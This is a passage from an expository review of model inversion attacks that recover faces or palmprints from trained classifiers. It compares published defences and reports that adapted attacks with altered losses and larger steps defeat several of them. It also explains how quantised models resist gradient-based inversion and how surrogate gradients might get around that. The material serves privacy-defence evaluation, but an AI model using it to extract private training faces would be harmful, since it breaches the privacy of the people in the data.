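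MIDRE (2025) erases a random part of each training image, so the classifier seldom trains on a complete face. The attacker's generator produces complete faces, and MIDRE's designers expect this mismatch to make the reconstructions worse.

Smith and colleagues compared all eight on the same networks. These are the accuracies on real test photographs for ResNet-152, in per cent:

| Defence | FaceScrub | CelebA |
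|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3 | 84.5 |
| MID | 95.0 | 80.2 |
| BiDO | 92.0 | 74.7 |
| TL-DMI | 89.1 | 81.4 |
| Negative label smoothing | 91.1 | 80.5 |
| RoLSS | 88.6 | 53.7 |
| RoLSS-SSF | 86.9 | 42.8 |
| Trap-MID | 92.6 | 80.6 |
| MIDRE | 94.1 | 75.6 |

Differences of one or two percentage points in accuracy may come from variation between training runs. Torp and colleagues' undefended ResNet-152 was 95.8% accurate on FaceScrub, so MID's apparent gain is probably not meaningful. On CelebA, every defence reduced accuracy, by 3 to 4 points for TL-DMI, Trap-MID, MID and negative label smoothing, and by 9 to 10 points for MIDRE and BiDO.

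RoLSS and RoLSS-SSF lowered accuracy on CelebA by 31 and 42 points, which would make the classifier useless for most purposes. RoLSS-SSF is milder and should lower accuracy less than RoLSS. It did so on another network, DenseNet-169, where accuracy on FaceScrub was 88.6% with RoLSS-SSF and 73.2% with RoLSS. Choosing the settings more carefully might therefore reduce the loss of accuracy on ResNet-152.

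### A different loss and larger steps

Researchers usually test these defences with the Plug-and-Play attack at its published settings. If attack accuracy is low, the classifier may hold little that an attacker can recover, or the defence may have disrupted this particular search. Smith and colleagues point out that research on adversarial examples had the same problem, and that several defences appeared strong until attackers adapted to them.

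They increased the initial step size from 0.005 to 0.05 and replaced the Poincaré loss with ordinary cross-entropy or cross-entropy with negative label smoothing. The smoothed loss uses the defence's formula with $\alpha = -0.05$. Its derivative with respect to the attacked person's logit is $p_c - q_c$, which approaches about −0.05 as the score approaches 1. The derivative of ordinary cross-entropy approaches 0, which is the problem the Poincaré loss was meant to solve.

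The target classifiers and the FFHQ generator stayed the same. Besides the eight defences and an undefended classifier, the study covered anti-adversarial training, which makes a classifier rely on features that people can't see. It also covered three ordinary training methods: adversarial training with a smaller pixel bound, adversarial training with a larger one, and MixUp, which blends pairs of training pictures and their labels to make a classifier more accurate on new pictures. The 13 kinds of classifier, two datasets, two network designs and three versions of the attack made 156 combinations, each tested on 100 people.

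The table gives attack accuracy in per cent for ResNet-152. "Strongest" is the highest figure among the usual attack and the two altered ones.

| Target classifier | FaceScrub, usual | FaceScrub, strongest | CelebA, usual | CelebA, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3 | 96.9 | 45.9 | 69.5 |
| MID | 39.1 | 59.0 | 47.4 | 78.1 |
| BiDO | 75.4 | 87.6 | 36.2 | 52.1 |
| TL-DMI | 15.1 | 45.9 | 28.1 | 51.3 |
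| Negative label smoothing | 10.5 | 69.2 | 34.0 | 35.9 |
| RoLSS | 47.4 | 63.1 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| RoLSS-SSF | 34.3 | 49.2 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Trap-MID | 40.1 | 87.3 | 9.2 | 30.2 |
| MIDRE | 45.6 | 70.4 | 16.7 | 25.8 |
| Anti-adversarial training | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| MixUp | 48.8 | 90.6 | 25.6 | 66.8 |
| Adversarial training, smaller bound | 67.6 | 84.2 | 41.5 | 56.9 |
| Adversarial training, larger bound | 43.0 | 63.2 | 26.6 | 36.4 |

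The altered attacks did better in 25 of the 26 cases. A real attacker has no evaluation classifier to choose the strongest version with, but would hardly need one, because negative label smoothing with large steps was the strongest for 10 of the 13 FaceScrub classifiers and only 3 to 4 percentage points behind cross-entropy for MID and MixUp.

FaceNet distance supports the result for the two defences against which attack accuracy rose most. The distance fell from 1.22 to 0.80 with negative label smoothing and from 0.98 to 0.78 with Trap-MID, compared with 0.81 for the usual attack on the undefended classifier.

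The two altered attacks use the same step size, so comparing them shows how much the loss matters. Against Trap-MID they reached 87.3% and 85.1%, which suggests that the choice of loss mattered little there. The larger steps may have carried the search past the decoys, but Smith and colleagues didn't test the old loss with larger steps. Against the classifier trained with negative label smoothing, the attack with the borrowed loss reached 69.2% and the one with cross-entropy reached 46.7%.

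In its original evaluation, negative label smoothing was tested against attacks with other losses and other step sizes, but not against cross-entropy and larger steps together. The original tests of Trap-MID and MIDRE also included adapted attacks, but mainly ones in which the attacker knows about the triggers or the erased areas. The attack that Smith and colleagues used needs no such knowledge.

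An attacker can't tell in advance from the gradients whether a defence will work. The usual attack mostly failed against negative label smoothing, even though its gradients traced the eyes, nose and mouth. With Trap-MID, the gradients were sparse and looked much less like a face, but the adapted attack succeeded on most people.

### What remains of each defence

The changes also helped against the undefended classifier, so part of every increase comes from a better attack and not from a broken defence. A fairer measure divides a defended classifier's attack accuracy by the undefended one's under the same conditions. For FaceScrub, the results in per cent are:

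| Defence | Usual attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| MID | 48 | 61 |
| BiDO | 92 | 90 |
| TL-DMI | 18 | 47 |
| Negative label smoothing | 13 | 71 |
| RoLSS | 58 | 65 |
| RoLSS-SSF | 42 | 51 |
| Trap-MID | 49 | 90 |
| MIDRE | 55 | 73 |

On this measure BiDO never protected much, and the adapted attack did not weaken it further. Trap-MID lost most of its effect and ended level with BiDO. Negative label smoothing fell from first to fifth among the eight defences, although it still prevented more than a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. TL-DMI kept the most protection, halving attack accuracy while lowering the classifier's accuracy on real photographs by about 5 points. RoLSS-SSF protected almost as well but lowered that accuracy by 7 points.

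The defences rank differently on CelebA, where negative label smoothing worked well, with 35.9% compared with 69.5% for the undefended classifier. It didn't work on DenseNet-169, where the usual attack reached 52.8% with the defence and 50.3% without it. MIDRE cut leakage by more than 60% on the CelebA ResNet-152 but lowered accuracy by 9 points. MID's classifier was less accurate than the undefended one and leaked more under both attacks. RoLSS and RoLSS-SSF had low figures but are of little use to an owner, because their classifiers could no longer recognise about half of the people in real photographs.

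MixUp gave little protection against the adapted attack, which was 90.6% accurate against the FaceScrub classifier trained with it, close to the figure for no defence. The usual attack was only 48.8% accurate against that classifier, which was also the most accurate of the 13, at 97.1%. MixUp had therefore seemed to protect against inversion without reducing classification accuracy.

No single version of the attack is strongest in every setting. When Smith and colleagues made the same changes to IF-GMI, which also adjusts features inside the generator, most results on FaceScrub stayed the same or got worse. Against the undefended classifier, attack accuracy fell from 97.6% to 90.8% with negative label smoothing and to 78.1% with cross-entropy. Accuracy again rose against the classifier trained with negative label smoothing, from 8.7% to 53.2%. Unaltered IF-GMI was more successful against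 MIDRE (77.4%) and BiDO (93.5%) than any version of Plug-and-Play. The percentages in both tables are therefore lower bounds on how much each classifier leaks by this measure.

Anti-adversarial training is the only method that neither set of changes weakened much, and the highest result against it on FaceScrub was 7.1%. Its classifier was 94.1% accurate on unaltered photographs, but only 11.9% accurate when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.00001, which is far too little to store in an ordinary picture file. At the usual bound of 0.031, both this classifier and the undefended one had zero accuracy, so an owner loses little there by using the method, unless they have or want other protection against adversarial examples.

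### The same images under a robust evaluator

All these figures depend on an evaluation classifier that accepts many faces a person would reject. Smith and colleagues therefore trained a second evaluation classifier adversarially, so that it would rely more on features that people can see. On real FaceScrub photographs it was 93.3% accurate, compared with 96.9% for the usual one. Both then scored the same reconstructions from the usual attack:

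| Target classifier | Usual evaluator (%) | Robust evaluator (%) | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3 | 46.3 | 0.81 |
| Negative label smoothing | 10.5 | 6.9 | 1.22 |
| Trap-MID | 40.1 | 23.2 | 0.98 |
| Adversarial training, smaller bound | 67.6 | 93.4 | 0.76 |
| Adversarial training, larger bound | 43.0 | 90.1 | 0.85 |

Adversarial training with the larger bound raises leakage from 46% to 90% when measured with the robust evaluator. With the usual evaluator, attack accuracy falls from 82% to 43%, which makes the training look like a defence. If the robust evaluator is accurate, the result would agree with research from 2019, cited by Smith and colleagues, which found that adversarial training makes classifiers easier to invert. An owner who defends against AdvGAN this way would then expose the training data more.

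The high scores may also reflect similar training. The robust evaluator and the classifier with the larger bound had the same kind of adversarial training, with the same bound of 0.031, so they may share quirks as well as a reliance on visible features. FaceNet gives a slightly greater distance for reconstructions from that classifier than for those from the undefended one, which doesn't suggest twice the leakage. But FaceNet may also respond to features that people can't see. Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluator as ground truth, and the obvious way to settle the matter would be to ask people to compare the faces.

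The doubt matters less for the eight defences. With the strongest attack, the robust evaluator accepted 34% of reconstructions for TL-DMI, 48% for negative label smoothing and 66% for Trap-MID, compared with 76% for the undefended classifier. TL-DMI still leaked the least, and BiDO and Trap-MID the most.

### How well robustness predicts what leaks

Torp and colleagues had fitted their formula, which predicts attack accuracy from clean and robust accuracy, only to undefended classifiers and those with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI. Smith and colleagues applied it to 32 classifiers with other defences or training methods, and with the published coefficients it fitted them poorly. They then fitted the coefficients again, on 16 of their own classifiers of the original kinds, and predicted the other 32 under four conditions:

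| Coefficients | Attack | Evaluator | Pseudo-$R^2$ | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Usual | Usual | 0.317 | 34.3 |
| New | Usual | Usual | 0.598 | 28.1 |
| New | Strongest | Usual | 0.655 | 20.5 |
| New | Usual | Robust | 0.701 | 16.4 |
| New | Strongest | Robust | 0.740 | 15.6 |

The new coefficients alone account for about two thirds of the rise from 0.317 to 0.740, before any change to the attack or the evaluator. The other changes have more effect on the size of the errors, which they reduce from 28 percentage points to 16.

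Smith and colleagues conclude that robustness predicts leakage across defences and can serve as a warning that doesn't depend on any one attack. But with an error of 16 points, classifiers with similar robustness can still leak very different amounts. On FaceScrub, the TL-DMI and Trap-MID versions of ResNet-152 had almost the same robust accuracy. Both scored zero at a bound of 0.0005, and they scored 84% and 86% at 0.00001. Yet the strongest attack reached 46% against one and 87% against the other.

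### Integer arithmetic blocks the gradient

Some classifiers resist white-box attacks by accident. To run a network on a phone or another small device, owners often quantise it, which means storing its weights and internal values with fewer bits. A quantiser with step size $s$ replaces a value $v$ with

$$\hat{v} = s \cdot \mathrm{clip}\left(\mathrm{round}\left(\frac{v}{s}\right),\, q_{\min},\, q_{\max}\right).$$

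If $s = 0.1$, both 0.234 and 0.236 become 0.2. A small change in $v$ almost never changes the result, so the derivative is zero nearly everywhere, and backpropagation multiplies the gradient for all earlier steps by zero.

Liu and Zhu (2026), in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, tried PLG-MI on two palmprint classifiers that used 8-bit integers. For a vision transformer, the gradient was exactly zero. For a ResNet-50, the software couldn't compute a gradient because its integer operations have no backward pass. They therefore left white-box attacks out of their main tests and used attacks that only query the classifier.

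Those attacks still worked. Liu and Zhu counted a success only if both the target classifier and an independent evaluator recognised the intended person. Their palmprint classifier covered 50 people, and the results are in per cent:

| Precision | Accuracy on real palmprints | RL-MIA (uses scores) | BREP-MI (uses labels only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 99.0 | 54 | 20 |
| 8 bits | 98.0 | 40 | 30 |
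| 6 bits | 98.0 | 28 | 18 |
| 4 bits | 60.1 | 32 | 20 |

At 8 bits, where the gradient had vanished, the label-only attack recovered 15 people instead of 10. The increase may be due to chance with so few people, but there is no sign of protection. Liu and Zhu also estimated how much information the classifier's predictions carry about its input, and found that this amount hardly changed at 8 or 6 bits.

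The missing gradient therefore hinders one method, and probably only slightly. An attacker with white-box access can multiply the stored integers by the step sizes to rebuild the weights as ordinary numbers. Internal values are still rounded, but the attacker can keep the rounding in the forward pass and use the derivative of a smooth function in the backward pass. Liu and Zhu use such surrogate gradients to tune their quantised networks. They didn't try them in an attack, so nobody has shown how much of PLG-MI's usual accuracy would return in this setting.

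Liu and Zhu's tuning is meant to make quantisation an effective defence. It adjusts the step sizes and the direction of rounding to regain accuracy, but penalises changes that move the classifier's outputs or features for different people further apart than they were just after quantisation. At 4 bits, the tuned palmprint classifier was 96.6% accurate, and RL-MIA's success fell to 26% and BREP-MI's to 12%. The benefit was much smaller for irises, where RL-MIA's success fell from 90.7% to 86.7% and the classifier was 92.7% accurate. Liu and Zhu chose the tuned versions by their accuracy on the test pictures, so the accuracy figures are somewhat optimistic.

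A defence called SSD alters the classifier's scores before they are returned. Combining it with quantisation lowered BREP-MI's success against one iris classifier from 63% to 37%, and the classifier's accuracy from 92.8% to 87.6%. SSD can help only against attackers who have to query the classifier, because anyone who has the weights can skip the alteration.
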